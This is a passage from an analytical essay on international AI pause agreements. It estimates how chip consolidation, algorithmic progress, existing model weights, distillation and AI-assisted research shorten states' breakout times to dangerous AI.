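If the host still takes 10 days to gain control of the site, its breakout time falls over two years from about 25 days to 12 at the 3-fold rate, and to just over 10 at the 10-fold rate. No improvement in algorithms could get it below 10 days. Even so, if other states needed 15 days to respond, they could stop the host today but not in two years at either rate.

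A non-host state would save far more time. Suppose it can divert 1,000 H100-equivalents a month. If it collects all its chips before training, its fastest plan is to spend half the time collecting and half training, which today would take about 44 months. After two years of progress, the same plan would take 15 months at the 3-fold rate and a little over 4 at the 10-fold rate. The number of chips needed would fall from 22,000 to about 7,300 at the 3-fold rate or 2,200 at the 10-fold rate, making them harder to spot by satellite.

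The agreement's limits would also become less effective over time. At the 10-fold rate, a permitted run of 1e24 FLOP could produce a model as capable as Grok 4 in less than three years, and at the 3-fold rate in less than six. Scher and colleagues point out that the largest cluster a state can safely leave unmonitored shrinks at the same rate. At the 3-fold rate, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to 5 after one year and to fewer than 2 after two years. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider undesirable and perhaps impossible.

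The MIRI draft would therefore restrict research as well as hardware. Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps as much as steady progress, and cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold. Barnett thinks any pause longer than a few months would probably need some research restrictions, but expects them to be hard to verify. Governments that keep inspectors out of their military data centres may also refuse to disclose classified research.

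### Starting from an existing model

A state that already has a strong model's weights can train that model further instead of starting from scratch. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 1e24 FLOP and publicly released the weights of many of them. The MIRI draft accepts that people will keep using these models but caps further training at 1e23 FLOP. On its assumptions about speed, 16 undeclared H100s could reach that cap in about 73 days. A host with a million chips could pass it in about four minutes.

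Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how much further training it would take to turn an existing model into a dangerous one. There is some evidence of how much further training can add, though. Epoch AI cites a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on science and mathematics tests from early reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. If further training took a tenth as much computation as the reference run, a non-host with 40,000 hidden chips would finish in about five weeks instead of a year. A host with a million would finish in about 11 days instead of 25. The host's time falls by a smaller proportion because, again, it includes the time needed to gain control.

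A violator may not need the weights if it can train a smaller model to imitate a stronger one, a method called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the original model's abilities and took 3 per cent as much computation to train. A state under inspection might find it easier to collect a model's answers than to smuggle in chips.

Governments can't easily take this head start away. Barnett notes that the weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Developers make many copies during training and have no reliable way to prove that they have deleted them all. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. A data centre that runs models for customers also has the models' weights on site, so a host state that seized it might get the models along with the chips, unless the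 owner had encrypted the weights and kept the keys elsewhere.

### A target of two to three years

A September 2026 proposal would define an AI pause by breakout time, the measure used in the 2015 Iran deal. Governments would permit a model only if a skilled, well-funded team starting from it would need at least two to three years to reach dangerous capabilities. The proposal counts an AI as dangerous if it can improve itself without human help or enable biological attacks on people.

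Its author wants a true breakout time of at least one year, so that slow institutions can react. Because AI progress is hard to predict, the author aims for two or three years, so that even if a three-year target yields only one year, the result is acceptable. A one-year target might yield only four months, which the author considers too short. The author admits that the one-year figure is somewhat arbitrary and defends it partly by noting that many organizations hold their top-level meetings once a year.

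The author also believes that AI developers are only one or two years from self-improving AI, so meeting the target would mean going back to weaker models. The proposal suggests destroying the weights of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's newest models. Governments could also allow a stronger model but fewer chips, or the reverse, and tighten either limit if somebody leaked a better algorithm.

Choosing the limits to fit the response time is a good idea, but the proposal offers little support for the specific limits it sets. It allows for an error of about a factor of three, and the uncertainty about algorithms alone is much larger. Ho's range for algorithmic progress, a factor of 2 to 50 per year, implies that the computation needed could fall by a factor of 4 to 2,500 over two years. Destroying weights is also a weak safeguard if nobody can verify it.

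The two-year target is especially hard for hosts to meet. In two years, a million H100-equivalents could perform about 2.5e28 FLOP, or 50 times the reference run. A host with that many would be two years from danger only if a dangerous model required at least that much additional computation, even with any better algorithms the host discovered along the way, and nobody knows whether it would. If the reference run were enough, the host could keep only about 20,000 H100-equivalents and still meet the target.

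### How much AI speeds up AI research

If AI systems do more of the research themselves, algorithms could improve faster than any historical rate. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that claim about Anthropic's model, and also that human review of the code has become the new bottleneck. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives some outside evidence from the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Contributors merged code that would have taken very high effort on about 8 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 per cent a year earlier. Neither figure measures how much faster the models are improving.

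Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress would keep accelerating without more people or chips. In their basic model, better algorithms affect research directly, usually by making the next discovery harder, and indirectly, by producing more capable AI that helps with the research. Progress accelerates on its own if:

direct effect + (effect of algorithms on AI ability × effect of AI ability on research) > 1

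Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. If the effects add up to more than 1, making algorithms 1 per cent better speeds up discoveries by more than 1 per cent. If the sum is less than 1, growth gradually slows without more people or chips.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress would require each one-point gain on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9 per cent since coding agents came out. At that rate, a model ten points better would make research about 2.4 times as productive, short of the roughly 4 times needed. They call the calculation back-of-the-envelope and see signs that AI's effect on productivity is getting stronger.

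A shortage of chips for experiments could weaken it again. Ho expects this kind of bottleneck to prevent an extreme acceleration, but still gives a roughly 15 per cent chance that automated research would improve software 100,000-fold in a year. Training a model like Grok 4 would then take only 5e21 FLOP. Sixteen undeclared H100s could do that in about four days, so no agreement based on counting chips would work.

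### Which arrangement suffers more

Large stockpiles and AI-assisted research do more harm under consolidation. A host that seizes a million chips can use some of them to run AI researchers and test their ideas on a scale that a non-host with a few thousand chips can't match. This matters most when pooling gives a small state that many chips, and hardly at all for the United States, which has them either way.

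Existing weights are more dangerous when chips are dispersed. A rich state with 110,000 H100-equivalents could train them further with a tenth of the reference run's compute in 13 days, and nobody would be inspecting its data centre. Under consolidation, it would first have to find hidden chips, although it would need far fewer than for a full run.

Better algorithms also weaken dispersal more than consolidation at first. Renting enough computing power for the reference run costs about $1.2 billion today. At the same rental prices, an equally capable model would cost about $130 million in two years if algorithms became 3 times as efficient each year, and $12 million if they became 10 times as efficient. Many poor states and private groups could then afford one. Under consolidation, they would still have to hide their chips or deceive an inspector.

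That advantage would run out once 16 undeclared chips could do the job in a year. If the model still fitted in the chips' memory, that point would come in about seven years at the 3-fold rate and in less than three and a half at the 10-fold rate. After that, consolidation would barely slow non-host states, while the hosts would still have their stockpiles.
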